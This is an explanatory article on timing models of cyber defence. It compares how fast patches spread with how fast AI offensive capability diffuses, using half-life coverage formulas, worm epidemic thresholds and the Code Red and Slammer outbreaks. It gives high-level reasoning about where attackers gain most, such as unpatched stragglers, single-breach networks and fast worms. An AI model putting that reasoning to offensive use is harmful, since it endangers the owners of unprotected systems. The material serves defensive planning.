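# Timing models of defensive deployment and the spread of AI offensive capability

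## Why a working defence can arrive too late

A defence protects only the systems where someone has deployed it. While a new defence spreads, the means of attack may also be spreading, from the few people who first had them to many others. An attacker who gets them early can look for systems that don't yet have the defence. Timing models of defensive deployment compare how fast the two spread. The clearest cases come from computer security, where the defence is often a software update and the means of attack may now come from an artificial intelligence (AI) model that finds and exploits software flaws.

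On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and selected makers and maintainers of important software would get to use it for defence. Anthropic also wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years". If both guesses are right, many systems will still be unprotected when attackers get the capability, however good the individual fixes are.

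### The life of one flaw

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its designers did not intend. One that Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. An attacker could remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. For the 27 years the flaw had existed, each new installation of the affected software exposed another machine, and the people who could have fixed the flaw did not know about it.

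Whoever finds a flaw still has to turn it into an *exploit*, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Defenders write exploits too. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (2024) lists both criminal hacking and defensive penetration testing, in which a team attacks a network to find its weak points, as uses of exploits. A *zero-day* is a flaw that somebody attacks before a fix exists, though Anthropic applies the word to any flaw that the software's developers do not know about, whether or not anyone has attacked it. The narrower sense suits questions of timing better, because it means the victim had no patch to install.

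Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw to the maintainers, who fixed it. In the past, some finders instead negotiated with the vendor in private, and others published everything at once, possibly without telling the vendor first. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes today's usual practice as coordinated disclosure, in which an intermediary helps the finder and the vendor work together, and the vendor has a fixed period to release a patch before the details are published.

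A *patch* is a change to installed software that corrects a fault. Releasing one completes most of the vendor's work, but users still have to install it. The release also tends to make the flaw public. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) observe in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that risk usually rises once a vulnerability becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to develop exploits for it. An *n-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit after its fix or its details become public, where *n* is the number of days since. Many victims of n-day attacks had not applied an available remedy.

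An organisation may have to delay a patch until it has a scheduled outage, has tested the patch, has updated other programs that interact with the patched one, or has trained its staff on a changed interface. If the vendor has stopped supporting the product, no patch will come. Souppaya and Scarfone also describe a divide inside organisations, where the people who run the business see patching as planned downtime that risks causing unplanned downtime. An owner who cannot patch can still disable the vulnerable feature or isolate the machine behind a firewall, but only a patch or an upgrade removes the flaw and keeps the function. Without either, the flaw remains until the owner replaces the component, which makes both the patch and the exploit useless.

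### Efficacy, balance and timing

People debating whether AI will help attackers or defenders often conflate three questions: whether a defence works, whether attack or defence has the advantage once both sides have deployed everything they can, and whether the defence is deployed in time.

Whether a defence works is the easiest question to settle. An engineer installs the patch on a test machine and runs the exploit against it. The result also applies to similar machines that have the patch, but the test doesn't measure how many machines have been patched.

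The question of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage is called the *offence-defence balance*, a term from international relations, where scholars first used it to judge how likely states were to go to war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, and asked how AI might change each. He found no single answer, partly because "balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, what each side spends, the damage done, the leverage a weak state gains over a strong one, or the inconvenience to users, such as having to remember thirty passwords. A technology could move these in different directions. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable, and thinks it more useful to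 ask whether a given change favours attack or defence.

Suppose a patch stops an exploit completely and every affected machine will have it within two years. If the exploit becomes widely available after six months, when 40% of those machines have the patch, attackers can still target the other 60%. If it becomes available after two years, they can target none. The two cases differ only in when the exploit becomes available, so someone who is confident that defence will prevail in the long run still needs a separate argument about the period before it does.

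*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a stream of vulnerabilities, each of which draws a growing population of attackers until defenders discover and patch it. The paper measures risk by the number of exploits a vulnerability experiences before defenders patch it. The expected number stays finite only while the attackers' growth rate remains below both the rate at which defenders discover vulnerabilities and the effective rate at which they patch them, so the slower of the two defensive steps sets the limit. In the model, AI that speeds up attack and defence by the same factor can still make security worse, because it can move the defenders' bottleneck from one step to another and push the system past the threshold beyond which expected exploits grow without bound. How close real software is to that threshold is an empirical question, but the result is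 a good reason not to infer safety from both sides having the same tools.

### Coverage, diffusion and the adaptation buffer

*Coverage*, written C(t), is the share of relevant systems on which a defence is working at time t. If 1,000 hospitals run a vulnerable program and 700 have a working fix on day 30, then C(30) = 0.7. The 700 can include hospitals that have successfully blocked the attack without installing the patch, but not those that have only downloaded it.

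*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the developer who reaches it first to everyone else. The *diffusion lag*, L, is the time between a capability's first appearance in one developer's model and its availability to many actors. They may get it when other companies catch up or when somebody publishes an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A leading company can limit who uses its own model, but that does not stop others from building an equivalent.

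Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed in 2025 that defenders should treat this lag as a resource. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she used the term *adaptation buffer* for the gap between frontier models (the most advanced at a given moment) and models that have already spread. During this limited period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She argued that the best model at any time keeps getting more expensive to train, while the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, should therefore become cheap, so she prefers preparing for it to trying to withhold it indefinitely.

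The preparation need not involve AI. Toner's examples include teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats, planning for recovery after large attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and means these only as a sketch.

She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, which increases L itself. Forecasters can also recognise a dangerous capability before it arrives, which leaves L unchanged but lets defenders start sooner. She thinks tests at leading AI companies had already given clear enough warning about models that help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun by the time she wrote.

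Holding back the release of advanced models may slow defensive deployment. After the Mythos announcement, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, warned in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that a focus on keeping such models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from upgrading cyber infrastructure. If so, a government could delay the spread of offensive capability by a few months and lose that time again through slower defensive coverage. This is not inevitable, but it means that the speed of spread and the speed of defence are not always independent.

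Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make. She also says that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide circulation much better at hacking. No release policy would address that possibility. The lag would be close to zero, and there would be no restricted frontier model to provide advance notice.

Others had worked on both halves of the problem before her. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who gets them from *adaptation*, which takes the capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the resulting harm. Climate policy has a similar distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences. The paper divides adaptation by the point at which it interrupts an attack. Its example is a criminal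 who uses a language model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. Making it harder to obtain the employees' names and contact details is *avoidance*, because it hinders the attempt. Training staff to recognise such emails is *defence*, because it makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Planting false documents on the company's servers is *remedy*, because it limits what a successful thief can do with the stolen files.

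Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess risks, choose responses, implement them and measure how well they work. Each cycle takes time. Measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood, and Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI may produce new problems faster than society can implement solutions, with some of the damage irreversible. They also anticipated much of the buffer idea when they suggested that frontier systems could find and repair vulnerabilities before widely available systems could exploit them. However, their framework includes no rates, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular defence will be early or late. Mathematical work on patching had already begun to supply rates. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled the race between patch and exploit after a flaw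 becomes public, and found that installing patches faster could matter more than writing patches or exploits faster.

### One model, many organisations

Someone with a capable general model can look for ways into many products, while an exploit of the older kind gives access to only one. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, other developers who build comparably strong coding models will probably gain similar offensive capabilities, even if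 they don't intend to.

The same skills serve attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, gives this dual use as a main reason for restricting access. The danger does not end when a vendor issues a patch. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* noted that attackers with such a model could write exploits for known but unpatched weaknesses as well as for new ones. When a model of this kind becomes widely available, defenders therefore face attacks on many products at about the same time.

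Defenders can use AI to find flaws and write patches, but getting patches onto machines still depends on hospitals, water utilities, small firms and volunteer software projects, each with its own staff and schedule. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expects severe vulnerability until new defences are fully in place, with a significant risk that attackers will move faster than defenders can respond under older procedures. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also finds that the strongest results for AI-based defence still come from pilots and controlled settings.

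On 22 May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. That implies a lag, L, of about 7 to 13 months from the announcement in April, or about 9 to 15 months from 24 February, when Anthropic first let its staff use an early version. They gave the 6 to 12 months as a belief without deriving it, and Anthropic has some commercial interest in the impression that its model is well ahead.

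A lag of about a year is short compared with a defensive effort that "might take years", but the time needed to finish a defence is a poor guide to how exposed systems are along the way. A fix that reaches 95% of machines in three months and then takes five years to reach the rest leaves attackers far fewer targets after one year than a fix that spreads steadily over five years.

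## A minimal timing model and the parameters that decide it

Comparing a fix that reaches 95% of machines quickly with one that spreads steadily requires the whole curve of coverage over time and a date on which attackers get the capability. The model below contains little else. It is an illustration built from standard parts, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and not a forecast. Lohn and Jackson defended this kind of exercise when they modelled patches and exploits. They thought there was too much uncertainty for precise projections, but that writing a formula forces modellers to state assumptions that other people can dispute.

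### From a half-life to a curve

Count time in days from the first appearance of an offensive capability in one developer's model. Defenders begin to deploy after a *start delay*, s. From then on, suppose that half of the systems still waiting for the defence receive it in each period of h days, the *uptake half-life*. After one half-life, half of them have it. After two, three-quarters do, and after three, seven-eighths. Some systems may never get it, so coverage approaches a *coverage ceiling*, c, which can be lower than 100%. For any time t after s, coverage is

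C(t) = c · (1 − 2^(−(t−s)/h))

and before s it is zero. If the ceiling is below 100%, the half-life describes only the systems that will get the defence eventually.

Turning the formula round gives the time at which coverage reaches a target, g:

t(g) = s + h · log2(c / (c − g))

The base-2 logarithm counts halvings. When c is 100%, going from no coverage to 95% means shrinking the unprotected share by a factor of 20, which takes log2(20) ≈ 4.32 halvings. If the target g is equal to or above c, coverage never reaches it and t(g) is infinite. The defence is in time if t(g) is no longer than the diffusion lag L.

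A constant half-life implies that an owner who has ignored a patch for a year is as likely to install it tomorrow as one who heard about it this morning. That is hard to believe of any particular owner, but Lohn and Jackson used the same curve for patch installation and cited several researchers who had found it in data. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that the time to a patch had a heavy tail, with very long delays much more common than a constant half-life would predict. Their data record when projects repaired their code, not when users installed the repair, so they are only indirect evidence about installation. If installation times also have a heavy tail, the formula underestimates how long the last few per cent of systems stay unpatched.

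### A worked example

This example uses a half-life of 100 days, which is roughly what Lohn and Jackson drew from patching records. It assumes that deployment starts at once (s = 0) and eventually reaches everyone (c = 100%). The lag is 120 days, near the short end of the 4 to 7 months given in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of open and closed models.

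Reaching 95% coverage takes 4.32 half-lives, or about 432 days. Attackers get the capability on day 120, after 1.2 half-lives, when the unprotected share is still 2^(−1.2), or 43.5%. Coverage takes another 312 days to reach 95%.

To reach 95% by day 120, defenders would need a half-life of about 28 days (120 / 4.32), which means working 3.6 times as fast. With the original half-life, the lag would have to be 3.6 times as long. Neither looks like a small adjustment. Owners could save time by testing patches less, but that carries its own risk, which the formula leaves out. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, gives the example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world.

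### Changing one parameter at a time

The table starts from the worked example and changes a single parameter in each row.

| Case | Unprotected when the capability arrives | Day on which coverage reaches 95% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worked example: L = 120 days, h = 100 days, s = 0, c = 100% | 43.5% | 432 |
| Lag of 180 days | 29% | 432 |
| Half-life of 50 days | 19% | 216 |
| Start 30 days late | 54% | 462 |
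| Ceiling of 90% | 49% | never |

None of these defences reaches 95% coverage by the time attackers get the capability. Even with a half-life of 50 days, coverage reaches that target about three months late. But the share still unprotected when attackers get the capability ranges from 19% to 54% across the five cases. The five failures are therefore not equivalent, and the difference could matter a great deal to organisations that would be protected in some cases but not in others.

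If everyone will eventually get the defence, the share of systems still unprotected when the capability spreads is 2^(−(L−s)/h). This share depends only on the ratio (L−s)/h, which is the number of half-lives that defenders complete before the capability spreads. At a ratio of 1, half of the systems are unprotected, and at a ratio of 2, a quarter are. Doubling the lag to 240 days therefore has the same effect as halving the half-life to 50 days, and either leaves 19% of systems unprotected. Starting a day later has the same effect as shortening the lag by a day, and near the worked example either adds about 0.3 percentage points to the unprotected share.

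The start delay can also be negative, which is how the model would represent Toner's suggestion that forecasters should recognise a dangerous capability before it arrives. If defenders in the example began 60 days before the first model had the capability, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 1.8 and the unprotected share would fall to 29%, the same as with 60 extra days of lag. Starting early only helps if defenders already know what to deploy. They could start early on a general measure such as better network isolation, but not on a patch for an undiscovered flaw.

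For models at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's forecast implied a lag of about 7 to 13 months from the announcement. With a half-life of 100 days and an immediate start, 23% of systems would still be unprotected after 7 months and 6% after 13 months, so coverage would fall slightly short of the 95% target even with the longest lag.

With a ceiling below 100%, the unprotected share on arrival becomes

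(1 − c) + c · 2^(−(L−s)/h)

Only the second term shrinks as the ratio grows. With a ceiling of 90%, 49% of systems are unprotected on day 120. Ten of those 49 points are systems that will never get the defence, and the rest are systems that will get it later. The two groups become equal in size after about 3.2 half-lives, or day 317. After that, most unprotected systems are ones that faster deployment cannot help. Increasing the ratio from 5 to 10 reduces the unprotected share only from 12.8% to 10.1%, so further effort would be better spent on raising the ceiling, for instance by replacing equipment that its makers no longer support.

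A ceiling on coverage can delay the target even when the target is still attainable. If 96% of systems can eventually get the defence, reaching 95% coverage takes about 658 days instead of 432, because defenders have to reach almost every system that can ever get it.

The choice of curve can matter as much as the parameters. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a game-theoretic model of when an AI company should release a new system, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) assume that coverage rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after nine weeks. They chose nine weeks to match a reported mean of about 63 days to fix a flaw in the software sector. This seems generous to defenders, because if owners installed a patch at an even pace over 63 days, their mean wait would be only about 32 days. With a constant half-life, a mean wait of 63 days gives h of about 44 days and leaves 15% of systems unprotected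 on day 120, when the straight line leaves none.

### An uncertain arrival date

Nobody knows L in advance, and putting the best estimate into the formula underestimates the expected number of unprotected systems, even if that estimate is right on average. If the lag is equally likely to be 60 or 180 days, its mean is still 120 days, but the unprotected share is either 66% or 29%, which averages about 47% rather than 43.5%. This happens because coverage grows fastest at the start, so an early arrival raises the unprotected share more than an equally late one lowers it.

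Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats both times as random. In that model a developer gives selected defenders early access and publishes the model after a time τ. Defenders finish deploying at an average rate μ, and a sophisticated adversary gets an equivalent model elsewhere at an average rate λ. The probability that a defender finishes before both the adversary's success and the public release is

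μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The leading fraction is the chance that the defender would finish first if the developer never released the model, and the bracket accounts for the release deadline. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average, the adversary takes three months on average, and the developer waits a year before release. The defender finishes first only 11% of the time. Even if the developer never released the model, the defender's chance would be only one in nine, because the adversary will probably have a substitute within the first few months.

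In the same form, the worked example's half-life of 100 days becomes a mean deployment time of about 144 days. If the lag is random in the way Commey assumes, with a mean of 120 days and no scheduled release, a given system has a 45% chance of getting the defence first, so 55% of systems are unprotected on arrival, compared with 43.5% when the lag is exactly 120 days. Commey's distribution is very spread out, with many short lags and a few very long ones, so the true effect of uncertainty is probably smaller. Still, any uncertain lag with the same mean increases the expected unprotected share, as long as the half-life is constant and deployment starts on day 0.

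### From an arrival date to total harm

The share of systems unprotected on one day doesn't measure how long they stay unprotected. Using it also means treating diffusion as a single event, although actors usually acquire a capability over months or years. Bernardi and colleagues, writing in 2024, cite an estimate that 29 organisations had by then trained models with more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and those organisations did not all do so at the same time.

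Let A(t) be the number of actors who have the offensive capability at time t, and let each of them attack a randomly chosen system a times a day. An attack succeeds only if its target is unprotected. The expected number of successful attacks is then

H = a · ∫ A(t) · (1 − C(t)) dt

where the integral adds up the days from the first appearance of the capability onwards. Landolt and colleagues use the same product in a different setting, multiplying the damage from an exploit in each week by the share of systems without the patch.

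The simplest case is a step, in which nobody outside the first developer has the capability before day L and a fixed number of actors, N, have it afterwards. With a ceiling of 100%, the integral is

N · (h / ln 2) · 2^(−(L−s)/h)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. In the worked example this comes to about 63 days for each actor. In other words, the actor's random attacks succeed as often in total as they would in 63 days against a world with no defence at all. Ten actors making one attempt a day each would have about 630 successes.

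If the lag grows by one half-life, from 120 to 220 days, the last factor in the formula halves and the exposure falls from 63 to 31 days. Another 100 days would bring it to about 16. Each extra half-life of lag therefore prevents half as much harm as the one before. This is a reason to value even a modest delay while a defence is being deployed, and to doubt the value of extending a delay that is already several half-lives long. A delay prevents no harm if no one is deploying a defence in the meantime.

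Installation speed affects total exposure more than it affects the unprotected share. Doubling the lag or halving the half-life leaves 19% of systems unprotected when attackers arrive, but total exposure is about 27 days with the longer lag and 14 with the shorter half-life. Both changes reduce the share unprotected at arrival, but faster installation also protects the remaining systems sooner.

If coverage has a ceiling below 100%, some systems remain open for as long as they are in use, so total exposure keeps growing. With a ceiling of 90%, exposure in the first year after arrival is about 88 days, against 58 with full eventual coverage, and it grows by at least 36 days in every later year. The total then depends mainly on when owners retire the equipment or when attackers stop attacking it.

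Suppose that the number of capable actors keeps growing after day L, doubling every d days, while the unprotected share halves every h days. Their product, and with it the daily number of successful attacks, falls only if d is longer than h. If d is 200 days and h is 100 days, exposure is twice what it was in the step case, about 126 days for each of the original actors. If d is 50 days instead, successful attacks increase over time even as coverage improves, until the supply of new attackers runs out.

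This condition resembles the threshold that Cosandal and colleagues found. They calculate the number of exploits per flaw with nearly the same integral, but use the probability that the flaw is still unpatched instead of the unprotected share. In their numerical example, the attackers' net growth rate is 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and the effective patching rate is 0.20, which gives an expected 34 exploits per flaw. When AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, the attackers' net growth rate rises to 0.55, above the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the expected number becomes infinite. This happens because rare flaws survive for a very long time while the number of attackers keeps multiplying, not because every flaw draws endless attacks.

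Attacker growth more than triples in that example because Cosandal and colleagues assume that AI doubles the rate at which attackers arrive but leaves unchanged the rate at which each one carries out an exploit and leaves. If AI doubled the second rate too, net growth would be 0.30, which is below both defensive rates, and the total would stay finite. They also analyse a version in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and in that version the total is always finite. Comparing growth rates provides a useful warning, but the infinite total should not be taken literally.

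### Repeated rounds

Offensive capability arrives repeatedly. Suppose that a new level appears every 120 days, and that each level requires a new defence, which takes 432 days to reach 95% of systems. When a new level appears, defenders start one deployment while those they began 120, 240 and 360 days earlier are still under way, so four are unfinished. After 72 days the oldest reaches 95% and three remain, until the next level appears 48 days later. Defenders therefore never catch up, and the average number of unfinished deployments is 432 divided by 120, or 3.6.

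The overlap need not be a disaster, since the older deployments are well advanced. On the day a new level appears, the defences against the previous three levels, from newest to oldest, are missing from 43.5%, 19% and 8% of systems. The share of systems with at least one gap depends on whether the same owners are always late. If they are, it is 43.5%, because everyone who lacks an older defence also lacks the newer one. If lateness is random in each round, it is about 61%, counting rounds older than these three. Many software updates are cumulative, however, so installing the newest one also closes the older gaps.

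So far, each round has had the half-life it would have if it were the only one. Real deployments compete for the same technicians and maintenance periods. In Yun and colleagues' model, all open flaws share a fixed patching capacity, so each one takes longer to patch as the number grows. Toner similarly worries that very fast progress may force society to deal with several new kinds of misuse at once. To finish each deployment before the next begins, defenders would again need a half-life of about 28 days.

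### What the model leaves out

Attackers can scan the internet for unpatched machines and ignore the rest, so their success need not fall in proportion to coverage. If 5% of systems are unprotected and easy to find, an attacker who needs only one victim is hardly worse off than before deployment. Attackers can also learn from the patches themselves. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the adversary can either develop an exploit independently or work backwards from a released patch. The patch route accounts for at most 21% of exploits when there is one flaw, but up to 54% when there are two, because the attacker can take apart the patch for one flaw while working on the other. Starting deployment early can therefore make attackers ready sooner, so s and L are not independent, although the formula assumes they are.

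L and h may also be linked. During the lag, defenders may have exclusive use of a stronger model, which could help them work faster. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), whether this defence succeeds depends on the size of the gap between leading and widely available models, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage in the field. Landolt and colleagues assume that AI helps defenders find flaws and write and test patches faster, but does not make users install patches any sooner. When they gave both sides successively better models, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 a week and the defenders' expected losses barely changed. They attribute this to defenders having more steps to complete than attackers, and to the fixed pace of installation. Their estimates of what each model can do came from a language model playing a panel of five experts,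 so the numbers deserve little weight, but the mechanism is plausible.

Owners respond to attacks, which helps the defenders. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish proactive adaptation, which anticipates a harm, from reactive adaptation, which follows it. Suppose news of the first attacks makes owners install the defence four times as fast, so the half-life drops from 100 to 25 days on day 120. The unprotected share on arrival is still 43.5%, but total exposure falls from 63 days to 16. A model with a fixed half-life may therefore overstate the harm from attacks that people notice. The overstatement will be smaller for quiet espionage, where the victims have no reason to hurry. In either case, reaction comes too late for whoever is attacked first.

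A single half-life also hides differences between organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) separates "leading-edge" organisations, large technology companies that routinely invest heavily in security, from the "trailing-edge" ones that are its subject. Suppose that half of all systems belong to well-run organisations with a half-life of 50 days and the other half to organisations with a half-life of 241 days. Overall coverage is then 50% on day 100, as in the worked example, and on day 120 the unprotected share is 45% instead of 43.5%. The two cases are therefore hard to tell apart from total coverage in the first four months. But with two groups, coverage reaches 95% only after about 800 days, and on day 120 nearly four-fifths of the unprotected systems belong to the slower group. The damage could be lower or higher than the average suggests, depending on which organisations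 are in each group. A breach at a large technology company can affect millions of users, so early protection there prevents more harm than a count of machines would show. If the slower group includes hospitals and water utilities, however, the count understates the harm that remains possible.

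## How much coverage is enough

A target of 95% coverage is a convention. The right target depends on how harm grows with the number of unprotected systems. For some attacks, each extra per cent of coverage prevents the same amount of harm, so there is no natural target. An attack that spreads by itself dies out once coverage passes a threshold, which can be well below or well above 95%. If attackers need only one unprotected system to get in, even 99% coverage may be too little.

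### Three patterns of harm

Suppose thieves steal passwords from individual machines, and each theft hurts only that machine's owner. If the thieves try machines at random, total harm is proportional to the unprotected share, 1 − C. Raising coverage from 50% to 51% prevents as many thefts as raising it from 98% to 99%. Defenders should keep adding coverage until protecting one more machine costs more than the thefts it would prevent. Harm is no longer proportional to the unprotected share if the thieves scan for unprotected machines and skip the rest.

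A *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, are well-known examples. Let R be the number of machines that one infected machine would infect, before someone cleaned or disconnected it, if none were protected. With coverage C, it infects only R(1 − C) others. If that number is below one, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. This happens when

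C > 1 − 1/R

The coverage threshold is 80% for R = 5 and 95% for R = 20. This result comes from a standard model of human epidemics. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) gives the version for computers, in which the number of infectious machines grows only while the number of susceptible machines exceeds the removal rate divided by the infection rate. The result assumes *random mixing*, meaning that an infected machine is equally likely to attack any other.

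Sometimes a single breach is enough. One infected laptop inside an office firewall, for example, may be able to reach every other machine in the building. If each of n critical systems is protected with probability C, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unprotected is

1 − C^n

If each of 50 systems independently has a 95% chance of being covered, the chance that at least one is uncovered is 92%. Reducing that to 10% requires about 99.8% coverage. If deployment starts immediately and the uncovered share halves every 100 days, reaching that level takes about 890 days, roughly twice as long as reaching 95%.

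| Coverage | Machines open to theft | Machines that a worm with R = 5 eventually infects | Chance of a gap among 50 critical systems |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 25% | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | almost none | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | almost none | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | almost none | 39% |

The worm column uses the equation z = 1 − e^(−R(1−C)z) from the same epidemic model, where z is the share of unprotected machines that the worm eventually infects. Raising coverage from 75% to 80% nearly ends the outbreak, but it barely helps an organisation that cannot tolerate a single gap.

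The 92% figure depends heavily on the systems' gaps being independent. If one team maintains all 50 systems and patches them together, the chance of a gap could be as low as 5%. A second layer of defence also helps a great deal. If each system has two independent defences, each working with probability 95%, and an attacker has to defeat both, the chance that at least one system is open falls from 92% to 12%. Two partial defences may therefore be easier to achieve than 99.8% coverage with one. Lohn lists "Attackers Only Need One Success" among the arguments favouring attack and "Attackers must penetrate all defenses" among those favouring defence, and both can be true of the same network.

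### Code Red

In June 2001 a security company announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm called Code Red began exploiting the flaw in July, but its first version spread slowly because a programming error made every copy attack the same lists of addresses. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that on 19 July, 23 days after the patch was released, a corrected version infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

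Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the outbreak with one equation. If a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the number that one infected machine can infect per hour at the start, then

da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

The worm spreads almost exponentially at first, then slows as more of its attempts hit machines that are already infected. A value of K = 1.8 fitted the attack traffic recorded at one site. The model leaves out patching and cleaning during the outbreak, so the worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine, and only full coverage would stop it.

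Zou and colleagues added two factors. People patched, cleaned and disconnected machines, and the worm's own traffic overloaded some routers, which slowed its spread. In their two-factor model, the number of infectious machines, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = (β(t) · S(t) − γ) · I(t)

where S(t) is the number of machines still susceptible, β(t) is an infection rate that falls as congestion grows, and γ is the rate at which people clean or disconnect infected machines. Patching reduces S(t) as well as infection does. The model reproduces the decline in attack traffic during the last hours of 19 July, which the simpler equation cannot. It also gives a different picture of the damage. By 19:00 UTC the worm had infected about 60% of susceptible machines, not almost all of them, as Zou and colleagues say the simpler model implies.

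Zou and colleagues chose their parameters to match the data, so the better fit is only modest support for the model. They also cite measurements showing that more than 150,000 infected machines stopped spreading the worm before midnight, when its code was set to stop. Some of those machines may just have had fast clocks, since Moore, Shannon and Brown found that most infected machines stopped in the final hour.

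Dividing the initial infection rate (0.8) by the removal rate (0.05) gives an R of 16, so about 94% of the machines vulnerable on 19 July would have needed protection to prevent the outbreak. This estimate is rough, but what happened next is consistent with a high threshold. Staniford and colleagues found that K had dropped to about 0.7 when the worm became active again on 1 August, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the systems. Moore, Shannon and Brown tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day and found only 32% patched before the worm returned. Owners who had switched machines off or blocked the traffic without patching might explain some of the difference. Both estimates are far below 94%, and by midnight the worm was spreading from about 275,000 addresses.

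Code Red's copies attacked random addresses, so random mixing was a fair approximation apart from firewalls. Random mixing fits other worms less well. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in August, aimed seven-eighths of its attempts at addresses near the infected machine's own. Email viruses spread through people's address books. When an attack spreads locally, average coverage can be misleading. If a worm has R = 5 and stays mostly within one group of networks where coverage is 50%, each infected machine there infects about 2.5 others, even if coverage everywhere else is 99%.

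### Slammer and the time to react

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A researcher had found the flaw the previous July, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000. The paper estimates that each copy initially infected about 7 machines a minute and that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. Both times seem to be the average time one machine took to infect another. With continuous growth the actual doubling times would be about 30% shorter, but Slammer would still be more than 200 times as fast as Code Red.

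Slammer spread faster than Code Red mostly because it fitted into a single packet of data, which an infected machine could send out as fast as its connection allowed. Each copy of Code Red had to wait for a reply from an address before it could continue, and most addresses never replied.

At that speed, the epidemic threshold is close to full coverage. If people had needed an hour to clean or block each infected machine, one machine could have infected 420 others while targets lasted. With R = 420, the threshold is 99.8% of the machines that were vulnerable that morning. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) noted that worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than older computer viruses while people clean machines at about the same pace, and concluded that this invalidated most of the threshold assumptions in earlier research on viruses.

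Patching during such an outbreak is far too slow. Developing and testing a patch usually takes days, and even with the Code Red patch already available, it took sixteen days for most owners to remove the flaw. Blocking the worm's traffic is quicker. According to CAIDA, a San Diego group that measures internet traffic, defenders trying to limit a worm to 10% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours have less than 25 minutes if they block the addresses of infected machines, and less than three hours if they block data containing the worm. Those deadlines assume that each infected machine probes ten addresses a second, whereas Slammer averaged about 4,000. Many sites began blocking Slammer within an hour, which relieved congestion but came long after it had infected almost every susceptible machine.

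Against a fast worm, then, only the coverage on the day of its release counts. In the worked example, 56.5% of systems have the defence when attackers get the capability, which stops a worm only if its R is below about 2.3.

### Who remains unprotected

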